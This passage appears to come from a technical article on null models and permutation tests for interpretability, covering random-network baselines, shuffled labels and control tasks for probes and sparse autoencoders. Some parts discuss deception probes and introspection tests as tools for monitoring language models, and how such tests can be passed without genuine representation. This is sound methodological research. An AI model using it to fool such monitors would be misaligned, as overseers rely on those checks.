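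Binder and colleagues concluded that the test can show whether randomization affects a method's maps, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed how unstable such rankings are. They replaced SSIM with a measure of how much a map's complexity increases, relative to the original map, when the whole network is randomized. Guided Backpropagation then ranked above the plain gradient, reversing the original order. They also scored the reliability of the original test and two revised versions under small and large disturbances, and none scored above 0.74 out of a perfect 1.

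The outputs of all the methods that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree when the weights were randomized, so every method passed the yes-or-no version of the test. The test can still catch a method that ignores the weights on a particular task, but passing it is weak evidence in a method's favour.

### Sentiment and parts of speech in BERT

Researchers have since obtained plausible results from random networks with other methods, including SAEs and searches for algorithms. Comparing trained and random networks is simpler with probes than with saliency maps, because probe accuracies can be compared directly, without judging how similar two images are.

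*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs a formal version of the test on BERT, using 100 random reinitializations. For sentiment, the researchers averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of each of 1,000 film-review sentences, then trained a linear probe at each layer to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They measured accuracy by tenfold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the sentences and tests on the rest, rotating until every sentence has been tested. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer of the pretrained network, but the test could not distinguish that network from the random ones at any layer.

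The second experiment used 500 sentences and had the probe predict each word's part of speech. The pretrained network did significantly better than the random networks only in the middle layers. Even there, its advantage over the random networks was much smaller than its advantage over always guessing the most common tag.

BERT probably learned something about sentiment, but the test may have lacked the power to detect it. BERT's advantage over random networks rose steadily in the later layers, although it never reached significance. An accuracy of 75% on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a learned advantage of two or three points. The probe also had to fit 768 weights, one for each number in a BERT activation, from only 900 training sentences at a time. Without regularization, a probe with so many weights will partly fit noise,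 which lowers its accuracy and can hide a real difference between networks.

The number of random networks also limits power. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers needs at least 239 random networks, so with 100, no layer could have been significant under that correction, however accurate its probe. A researcher can avoid this problem by taking each network's best accuracy across all layers and doing a single test.

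More sentences would reduce the noise, but they might also shrink the difference between trained and untrained networks. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. When they trained probes on all their labelled data, from a collection of about 50,000 sentences, the untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of the best trained model at identifying parts of speech. On a harder task with 1,327 grammatical labels, it was 8 points behind. With only 1% of the data, it did worse than all the trained models on both tasks, and worse than giving each word its most frequent label.

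Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that an untrained network passes on the identities of nearby words. A probe trained on enough examples can memorize which label goes with each combination of words, so the probe itself learns the grammar. A trained network has already grouped words in ways that suit the task, so its probe needs fewer examples. The comparison between trained and random networks therefore depends on how much data the probe gets, and testing only one amount can give a misleading result.

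The sentiment experiment shows that the wide margin over random guessing is not evidence of learning, though researchers might have reported it as such. Whether BERT learned to represent sentiment remains open. To distinguish the absence of an advantage from a test too weak to detect one, researchers could repeat the test with several amounts of training data and report how large an advantage it would have detected at each.

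### What a random network passes on

The main objection to full reinitialization is that a random network still transmits much of its input. *Dead Salmons* points out that much of the information about parts of speech is already available in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. Even random embeddings give each word its own list of numbers, from which a probe can learn that "table" is usually a noun. The part-of-speech result therefore doesn't mean that BERT's other layers lack this information.

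A simple case shows why randomness destroys so little. Suppose a layer only multiplies its input $x$ by a square matrix $W$ of random weights, giving activations $h = Wx$. If the weights come from a continuous distribution such as the normal, $W$ has an inverse with probability 1. Now suppose that a linear probe with weights $a$ can read some property from the input as $a^\top x$. A probe on the activations can do exactly as well by using the weights $b = (W^{-1})^\top a$, since

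$$b^\top h = a^\top W^{-1} W x = a^\top x$$

Real layers are not linear, and a probe with limited data may not find the right weights, but scrambling the activations is still very different from erasing them.

Training can make some information harder to recover. Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify a nearby word from the activations at a given position, and the probes were more accurate on the untrained LSTM than on any trained model. If a researcher tested whether a trained LSTM carries the identities of nearby words by comparing it with fully reinitialized copies, she could not reject the null hypothesis however much data she had, even if the LSTM did carry them.

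Full reinitialization therefore tests whether training made a property easier to read, not whether the property is there. If a deception probe works just as well on random networks of the same architecture, it is relying on clues in the text that a separate classifier could also find. The probe may still detect lies, but its accuracy is not evidence that the model represents its own lying.

The answer can also depend on whether the researcher compares averages or individual layers. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) used probes to look for signs that Pythia-70M, a small language model, had memorized certain texts. Averaged over layers, the signal was 0.188 in a random version of the model and 0.323 in the trained one, so the architecture alone accounted for nearly three fifths of the effect. But the random network's signal peaked at 0.327 in the first layer and had disappeared by the sixth,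 while the trained network's peaked at 0.643 in the fourth and was still 0.241 in the sixth. The deeper layers therefore give much stronger evidence of learning than the averages do, though this control used a single random network.

For some questions, the information that a random network transmits is the finding. AI safety researchers would like models to report accurately on their own internal states. In one test of this ability, researchers add a vector to a model's activations while it reads one of nine sentences, then ask the model which sentence was altered. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) ran this test on OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. They also trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt.

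Before the model was trained, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% with shuffled labels and 11.1% for guessing. After the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, the probe reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model's answers were right 89.6% of the time.

Training clearly improved both the trace and the model's ability to report it. But some trace of the altered sentence reaches the end of the prompt even in an untrained network. Rubin and colleagues confirmed this in three more random networks, using a stronger vector and no question in the prompt. Their probe could still locate the altered sentence 21.5% of the time after 256 more tokens of text, compared with 10.9% when they added no vector. This doesn't rule out introspection, but a model might pass the test by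 learning to read this one trace, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it can report on its reasoning or its goals.

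## Randomizations that keep part of the trained network

A trained network may differ from a fully random one because of larger weights, better word embeddings, or the mechanism the researcher claims to have found. She can narrow down the explanation by using null models that keep part of the trained network and randomize the rest.

The main randomizations are listed below, roughly in order of how much of the trained network they preserve. Several are designed for transformers, the architecture of BERT and almost all current language models. A transformer passes token embeddings through a stack of blocks, each containing attention heads and a small feedforward network.

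| Null model | Preserved structure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Step-0 weights | The exact random weights from which training started | Did training change the result? |
| Matched Gaussian weights | The mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Does the result need more than weights of the right overall size? |
| Matched Gaussian weights with trained embeddings | The same, plus what the model learned about individual tokens | Did the blocks learn anything that affects the result? |
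| One block reinitialized | All trained weights outside that block | Does the result depend on this block's weights, given the rest? |
| Entries permuted within each layer | Every weight's value, but not its position | Does the arrangement of the weights matter? |
| Singular values kept, singular vectors randomized | How strongly each layer stretches its inputs, but not in which directions | Do the particular directions matter? |
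| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything the network had learned by that point | Did later training produce the result? |

The order is rough. Reinitializing one block leaves far more of the network intact than permuting the weights within every layer, and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) can come from early or late in training.

These nulls also differ in how many cases they supply. A researcher can draw as many Gaussian or permuted networks as she likes, but each training run has only one set of step-0 weights and one copy of each checkpoint. Unless she repeats the training, either one gives her a single null case, which is too few for a test. Checkpoints can still show when something was learned. In the introspection experiment on OLMo 3, for example, the trace of the altered sentence appeared before the ability to report it.

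### Resetting a layer and redrawing it

To find out whether a layer learned anything important, a researcher could return it to its step-0 weights or give it new random ones. The choice can reverse the conclusion. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tried both on a small network with three hidden layers, trained to recognize MNIST digits. When they gave any one layer new random weights, accuracy fell to chance. When they instead returned one layer to its step-0 weights, the network still worked well unless that layer was the first.

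Both replacements are random and contain nothing learned from the digits, but the rest of the network trained alongside the step-0 weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in a wide network the upper layers act as random projections, which scramble their input without losing the information that matters. The other layers can adapt to one particular scrambling, and that adaptation doesn't carry over to a new one.

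A researcher who only tried new random weights would conclude that every layer had learned something essential. This would be an example of the Jack Horner effect, because her null model does not preserve the fit between the network's layers.

Resetting one layer at a time can also produce the opposite error, making a layer look dispensable only because the others are still in place. In ResNet-152, an image classifier with many skip connections, resetting a single block raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 8.54% to 8.74% on average. But when Zhang and colleagues reset all the layers that had seemed unimportant, the network performed poorly.

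### Sparse autoencoders on randomized language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared several of these nulls in one experiment. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five variants:

- the trained model
- the step-0 model
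- a model with all its weights redrawn from Gaussian distributions that match the mean and variance of each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept, along with the output matrix that turns final activations into predictions
- a control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that a repeated word never produces the same input twice

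They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the most active latents for each token (here 32) and set the others to zero. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions. They trained the SAEs on 100 million tokens of text.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each one, based on texts that activated it. They scored the explanations with a test called fuzzing. They gave the same model passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activated the latent. The score is the AUC of these judgments.

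In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained network and the three randomized networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The randomized networks did worse than the trained network in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. In many settings, the SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and randomized networks similarly well. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two models where Heap and colleagues tried it.

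The experiment sampled only 100 latents per SAE and repeated seeds only for the smallest model, so it could have missed a modest advantage for the trained networks. It still shows that a high average score can occur without any learning. Researchers often cite such scores as evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

Heap and colleagues had expected the latents themselves to differ, and they found a simple measure that shows it. For each latent, they took the texts that activated it most and calculated what share $p_t$ of its total activation fell on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

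$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but tended to be lower in the randomized models, without the same rise, because most latents responded to one or a few tokens. One latent from the step-0 model responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes.

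The control's latents also had consistently high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. They responded to many unrelated tokens, and their explanations failed. Only the trained model had latents that responded to a variety of tokens and had accurate explanations. The number of latents with both high entropy and a high fuzzing score would therefore be a better test statistic than the average fuzzing score, which weights a latent for the word "trainers" the same as one for an abstract idea.

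Trained and random networks also differ in how often the same latents reappear when a researcher retrains the SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 from different random starting points. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had one with a similar direction. About half the latents were stable. The stable share fell sharply on a randomly initialized GPT-2, although the explanations could still score highly.

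However, an unstable latent is not necessarily an artifact. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs lie in much the same subspace, so the SAEs may represent the same learned structure with different directions. Researchers can also randomize parts of the SAE instead of the model, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did.

### Why random networks keep sparse structure

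Earlier comparisons had favoured trained networks more clearly. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), whose explanation scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

The one-layer result fits the trend in Pythia, where the gap was wider in smaller models. Heap and colleagues suggest that the chess result comes from a difference in the data. Many meaningful concepts in language are tied to particular words that appear rarely, so an SAE that picks out rare, separate signals will find something a person can name. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare or correspond to any single part of the input.

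A short calculation explains how such signals survive a random layer. Suppose the input to a layer is

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ lists the strengths of many features, most of them zero at any moment, $D$ gives each feature a direction, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. There may be more features than dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. If the layer multiplies its input by a random matrix $W$, the activations are

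$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The random layer's output has the same form as its input. The layer changes the directions of the features but not the features or their strengths. An SAE has to learn the directions anyway, so it can often recover the features after the random layer as well as before it.

The simplest features in a language model are the tokens, and each token has its own direction even when the embeddings are random. This is why SAEs on random networks find latents for single words. The control prevents this by giving a token a different vector each time it appears.

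Real layers are not linear, so Heap and colleagues also ran a simulation with a small nonlinear network. They created inputs from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. SAEs could reconstruct these inputs much more sparsely than Gaussian noise. Passing both the inputs and the noise through a random two-layer network removed most of this difference. The network's output was fairly sparse in both cases, which suggests that random networks can create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

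### Place names and trained embeddings

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama-2 models to predict the locations of places and the dates of people, artworks and news headlines. They concluded that language models possess "basic ingredients of a world model". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests the part of this claim about places on the smaller Pythia-160M, using a null model that keeps the trained embeddings.

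The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of each place name and trained a probe to predict latitude and longitude. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. $R^2$ was about 0.45 on the embeddings, before any block. They also made 100 copies of the network with the trained embeddings and random blocks. In these copies, $R^2$ fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained network's $R^2$ at the last layer was about 25 null standard deviations higher.

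The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond the geometry in its embeddings. The comparison with random blocks alone can't establish this, because random blocks damage the information they receive. Blocks that passed the embeddings on unchanged would keep $R^2$ at 0.45 and would also score above the null. A researcher who claims that the trained blocks add geographic information has to compare the final layer's $R^2$ with the embeddings' 0.45 as well as the random blocks' 0.38.

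The 0.45 also needs an explanation. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector based on the words it tends to appear with, so no network processes the place name. The probes still reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with the 0.88 to 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for Llama-2. Where Barenholtz could examine the transformers' advantage, it came mostly from putting places in the right country, not from ordering them correctly within a country.

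Embeddings trained on text therefore contain a lot of information about geography. A null that keeps them suffers from the Narcissus effect if the claim is that the whole network learned where places are, because every null network already contains part of what was learned. Keeping the embeddings is right if the claim is that the blocks compute locations, because the null then controls for the rival explanation that the location information comes from the embeddings.

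Some of the $R^2$ of 0.45 may not come from training the network. Even with random embeddings, a probe could learn that places with "San" in their names are often in Spanish-speaking countries. A researcher could measure this effect by also probing fully random networks. The difference between their $R^2$ and 0.45 would estimate how much of the 0.45 comes from training the embeddings.

The same issue affects claims about models' inner states. Barenholtz found that static embeddings could separate sentences describing pain from closely matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. A probe with a similar AUC on a language model's activations would be weak evidence that the model represents pain as anything more than word associations.

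### Shuffled weights and modularity

If a network consisted of separate modules, researchers could study each one and then combine what they learned. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested for modules by treating a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight. An algorithm divides the neurons into 12 clusters and calculates the normalized cut, or n-cut:

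$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{\text{connection strength leaving cluster } i}{\text{total connection strength of the neurons in cluster } i}$$

Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it. A lower n-cut means a more modular network.

Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with newly initialized networks and with 50 copies of itself in which they shuffled the weights within each layer. The table gives their average results for networks with four hidden layers, trained on MNIST. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. L1 regularization penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero.

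| Training method | n-cut at initialization | n-cut after training | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 10.2 to 10.4 | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| Dropout | 10.2 to 10.4 | 9.97 | 10.30 |
| L1 regularization | 10.2 to 10.4 | 9.06 | 6.50 |

With no regularization or with dropout, the trained networks are more modular than both nulls. With L1 regularization, the two nulls lead to opposite conclusions. The average n-cut after training is 9.06, lower than that of all 100 newly initialized networks. A researcher who used only those networks would report p = 1/101, or about 0.01, and conclude that training had made the network modular. But the shuffled copies average 6.50 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the trained network is about 18 standard deviations less modular than random arrangements of its own weights.

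About 86% of a cluster's connection strength leads outside the cluster at initialization, 76% after training, and 54% after shuffling. The share is probably lowest after shuffling because L1 regularization leaves a few strong connections among many weak ones, and scattering the strong ones at random forms small groups that are easy to separate. Training may instead concentrate the strong connections on the most useful neurons, which makes the network harder to divide.

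Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. Training with L1 regularization produced a network that is easier to divide into clusters because of the values of its weights. The arrangement of those weights makes the network harder to divide. The second result matters more to someone looking for modules organized for separate tasks. The Narcissus effect can't explain that result. A null that contains learned sparsity could hide an excess of modularity, but this alone would not make the trained network score far below the null.

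A one-sided test for modularity would give a p-value near 1 here and might lead a researcher to report nothing unusual, so it's worth reporting both tails of the null distribution. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the same work, contains similar cases. Five of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout were less modular than all 320 of their shuffled copies.

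Filan and colleagues also used a stricter shuffle on networks after pruning 90% of the weights. They left the zeros in place and permuted only the remaining weights, which preserves the pattern of connections. In the examples they show, networks shuffled this way were more modular than fully shuffled ones, so the pattern of connections explains part of the trained networks' modularity. The trained networks were more modular still, so the placement of the remaining weights within that pattern also matters.

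The method gave significant results for all six large image classifiers that Filan and colleagues tested, but some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-34 had an n-cut of 6.318, compared with a mean of 6.375 for its shuffled copies. It was 57 standard deviations below the mean, but less than 1% lower. Significant clusters also don't have to correspond to meaningful subtasks. When Filan and colleagues trained ten networks without dropout to memorize random labels for 3,000 images of random noise, every network was more modular than all its shuffled copies.

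### Learned norms and spectra

Permuting a layer's weights preserves their sizes but not the singular values of the weight matrix. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as $W = USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ rotate (and may reflect) and $S$ stretches each axis by a factor called a singular value. The columns of $U$ and $V$, called singular vectors, define the directions that get stretched. A researcher can preserve the full set of singular values, or spectrum, by keeping $S$ and replacing $U$ and $V$ with random rotations.

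Neither null is stricter than the other, because each preserves something the other destroys. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of random weights with mean 0 and variance 1/1,000 has singular values from 0 to about 2. Suppose training adds a component that strongly amplifies one direction, which raises the largest singular value to about 10. Randomizing the singular vectors leaves that value at 10. Permuting the entries spreads the component's strength over the whole matrix. Training raised the sum of the squared weights from about 1,000 to about 1,100, and permuting doesn't change that sum, so the permuted matrix resembles a random one with slightly larger weights. Its largest singular value is about $2\sqrt{1.1}$, or 2.1. However, permuting the entries of a pruned matrix keeps all its zeros, while randomizing its singular vectors removes nearly all of them.

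Real networks resemble this example in some respects. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) reports that, in the large pretrained networks it examined, singular vectors with small and intermediate singular values looked random. Those with large singular values did not, which suggests that they store information. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) describes earlier findings that a few singular values outside the random range account for nearly all of a network's information, and that setting the others to zero does not reduce accuracy. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko--Pastur Distribution* (2026) notes that spectra move away from their initial random form during training.

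The spectrum is therefore partly learned, so a null that keeps it can hide a learned effect. Suppose we claim that training made a layer act mainly along a few directions, and we test this by counting the singular values above the random range. Every null network has the same count as the trained network, so p = 1 however much the layer learned. This null works better for claims about which directions the layer amplifies, because it randomizes those directions.

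Weight norms raise a milder version of the same problem. Heap and colleagues noticed that their Gaussian networks, which match the size of the trained weights, resembled the trained models more closely than the step-0 networks did on some measures of SAE quality. They suspect that training changes the size of the weights and that this affects how activations grow from layer to layer. If so, a comparison with step-0 networks includes that effect of training, but one with matched Gaussian networks does not.

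Most of these nulls are too destructive for a deception probe, because permuted weights or random singular vectors leave a language model without grammar or facts, just as fully random weights do. If the researcher suspects that a specific stage of training taught the model to deceive, a late checkpoint from just before that stage is more useful because it keeps the grammar and facts. If the probe works equally well on that checkpoint, whatever it detects was already present before that stage began.

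## Shuffled labels and control tasks

A researcher can also keep the trained network unchanged and randomize the labels. The researcher then fits the probe to real activations from a model with its grammar and facts intact, but the labels "honest" and "deceptive" are unrelated to those activations. The same activations can be reused each time, so running a thousand null cases requires only fitting a thousand probes.

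### Permutation tests and exchangeability

In a label permutation test, the researcher trains a probe on the real labels and scores it. The researcher then shuffles the labels among the examples $B$ times, training and scoring a new probe in the same way after each shuffle. The p-value is again $(1 + b)/(B + 1)$, where $b$ is now the number of shuffled-label probes that score at least as high as the real-label probe. Each shuffle preserves the activations and the number of examples with each label, and removes only the link between activations and labels.

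The test assumes exchangeability, which means that under the null hypothesis every reassignment of the labels is as likely as the real one. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) states more generally that rearranging the data must not change their joint probability distribution. The data don't have to be normally distributed, but exchangeability usually fails if the observations come in groups.

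Suppose a researcher writes eight scenarios, four that call for a lie and four that call for an honest answer. She fills in each one with 100 different names, making 800 prompts. Suppose the model represents nothing about honesty, but its activations differ between scenarios. She trains a probe on a random half of the prompts and tests it on the rest. Every scenario occurs in both halves, so the probe can learn which four scenarios are labeled "deceptive" and reach 100% accuracy.

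If she shuffles the 800 labels freely, each scenario gets a mixture of both labels, so the probe has nothing to learn and its accuracy stays near 50%. With 999 shuffles, the probe's accuracy on the real labels has p = 0.001, even though the model has no representation of honesty.

The free shuffle treats the data as 800 independent examples when there are only eight, one per scenario. To repair the test, she can shuffle the labels among the scenarios and give each scenario's new label to all 100 of its prompts. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight scenarios deceptive. The probe can learn any of these labelings by recognizing the scenarios, so it scores 100% on every one, and p = 1.

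She should also test the probe on scenarios it has not seen. Even then, a free shuffle would greatly understate how much the probe's accuracy varies by chance, because the probe tends to get either all 100 prompts from a new scenario right or all of them wrong.

Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) point out in *Multi-level block permutation* that shuffling whole groups reduces statistical power. Swapping the two labels everywhere gives a probe with the same accuracy, so at least two of the 70 arrangements always match the real result, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. With six scenarios, there are only 20 arrangements and the smallest p-value is 0.1. She would then need more scenarios, because adding names could not make the result significant.

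### Shuffling patients' diagnoses

In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested probes on models pretrained on brain-wave recordings. One task was to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using 13,170 four-second segments from 65 participants. All of a person's segments have the same diagnosis, so Zare shuffled the diagnoses among participants, keeping one diagnosis per person, and refitted the probe after each shuffle. On a model called BIOT, the real diagnoses gave an AUC of 0.836. A hundred shuffles gave a mean AUC of 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.073. None reached the real value, so p = 1/101, or 0.0099.

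Another task was to detect seizures in 9,712 segments from 23 patients. Every patient contributed segments both with and without a seizure, so Zare shuffled the labels within each patient. The null standard deviation was 0.010, about a seventh of the earlier task's, although the number of segments was similar. The tasks also differ in other ways, but one would expect a wider null distribution when each person's labels move together.

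The width of the null distribution matters most for modest effects. Zare also tried to distinguish Alzheimer's from another form of dementia, using the REVE model and one averaged vector per person. The AUC was 0.670, above the 0.5 expected by chance, but nine of the 100 shuffles did at least as well (p = 0.099).

Beating the shuffled labels did not mean that pretraining had helped. On the first Alzheimer's task, the pretrained BIOT had an AUC of 0.836, and a copy with random weights had an AUC of 0.835. The recordings contained information related to the diagnoses, and the untrained network's outputs preserved it just as well.

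### What to repeat after each shuffle

A faster version of the test trains the probe once, on the real labels, and shuffles only the labels of the test examples. This validly tests whether a finished probe's outputs are related to the labels of fresh examples. But it can't reveal a flaw in how the researcher built the probe, because the labels are shuffled only afterward.

For example, a linear probe with 768 weights and no regularization can usually fit 500 examples perfectly, whatever their labels. If a researcher mistakenly scores it on its own training examples, its accuracy is 100%. If she then shuffles the labels only for scoring, accuracy falls to about 50%, so the original result looks highly significant. If she instead refits the probe after each shuffle, accuracy is 100% every time, so p = 1.

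As with random networks, every null case has to repeat the search for the best layer. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of 32 layers, scores them all on the same 100 prompts, and reports the best. If the probes were guessing independently, the best would get about 60% right on average. If she shuffles only that probe's test labels, 60% has a p-value of about 0.03. If she repeats the whole search after each shuffle, the best null probe also gets about 60%, and the apparent effect disappears. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller.

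When researchers fine-tune the network itself, they can shuffle the labels before fine-tuning. Zare fine-tuned REVE on correct and on scrambled diagnoses, then tested both versions on a Korean dataset. The average score was 0.8397 with correct labels and 0.8392 with scrambled ones. The runs with correct labels could train for longer, so the labels were not the only difference, but the result gives no evidence that correct labels helped.

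### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffling labels freely also fails to detect a probe that has only memorized which words are usually nouns. After a free shuffle, "table" gets a random label each time it occurs, so the probe has no consistent label to memorize for the word and the null accuracy is low.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying words and memorizing their labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and measured it on ELMo, an older LSTM language model.

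| Probe | Network | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained LSTM on ELMo's embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

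The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the control task, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. The control task also helps distinguish layer 2 from the untrained network, which does almost as well at parts of speech. Because words are easier to identify in the untrained network, Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on layer 2 relies less on memorization and more on what ELMo learned.

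A control task resembles a group shuffle in which each word is a group. It is not an exact permutation test, because a word can have several labels in the real task ("love" can be a noun or a verb) but only one in the control task. Selectivity is a difference in accuracy, not a p-value, and there is no agreed threshold for how much is enough.

Control accuracy depends both on the probe and on how easily it can identify words from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random network replaced the trained one, but in Hewitt and Liang's results it was higher for the untrained network.

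### Information and ease of extraction

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, called this a false dichotomy. They proposed that probing should estimate the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$:

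$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss on new examples can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the information. A better probe gives a tighter bound. They concluded that researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex, and saw no reason to penalize memorization, which is part of learning a language.

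Their own control keeps the real labels and degrades the representation. They replace each activation with a fixed vector for the word, which removes the context, and measure how much information is lost. They compared the multilingual version of BERT with static word vectors in 11 languages. For parts of speech, BERT had an advantage in only five. For grammatical relations, it had an advantage in all 11, but the advantage never exceeded about 12% of the total uncertainty about the label.

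In the other six languages, the estimated advantage for parts of speech was zero or negative. The true value can't be negative, because a function of the activations can't contain more information than the activations do. The negative estimates arose because the probes failed to extract all the information in the activations.

The same reasoning undermines mutual information as a measure of learning. If every sentence produces different activations, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, and a random network's activations can contain just as much. Pimentel and colleagues recommended studying how easily a probe can extract a property, but did not propose a way to measure that ease.

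Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, did propose one. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block uncompressed. Both of them train the same probe on it, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ possible labels, $t_1$ labels in the first block and $S$ blocks in total, the description length is

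$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. If a few examples are enough to learn the task, the probe predicts even the early blocks well and the total is short.

On ELMo's embedding layer, Voita and Titov's probe was 93.7% accurate at tagging parts of speech and 96.3% accurate on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. This can happen because embeddings contain no context, so the probe can't tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb, while the word's control label is always the same. The description length was 173 kilobits for the real task and 302 for the control, so the real labels were much easier to learn. Accuracy was higher on the control task for eight of ten probe designs, but description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

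### Recent control tasks

Researchers still use random labels for words, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) does, but they have also adapted the idea to other kinds of structure. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B reason step by step, then copied the activations from each token of this reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the copies led to a correct answer, and a linear probe learned to predict which ones would.

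Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe might have learned only to recognize an activation's position. One control gives all activations at the same position one random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The probe's average AUC over 25 tasks was 0.836 with the real labels, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the controls. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result.

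However, neither control preserves each question's success rate. A probe that detected easy questions could outperform both controls without distinguishing good activations from bad ones within the same chain of reasoning. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for this.

A control task may not control for memorization. As its control task, *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of image-and-text models, gave each question a random answer letter. Selectivity was above 25 points at one position in the model and below 10 at another. But if each question occurs only once, the probe has no repeated items to memorize, and the control is an ordinary label shuffle with a single draw.

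### Truth probes and aliased labels

Shuffling the labels breaks their link with the target property and with every other property that varies along with it, so a probe that reads any of these properties can beat the shuffled labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the target property.

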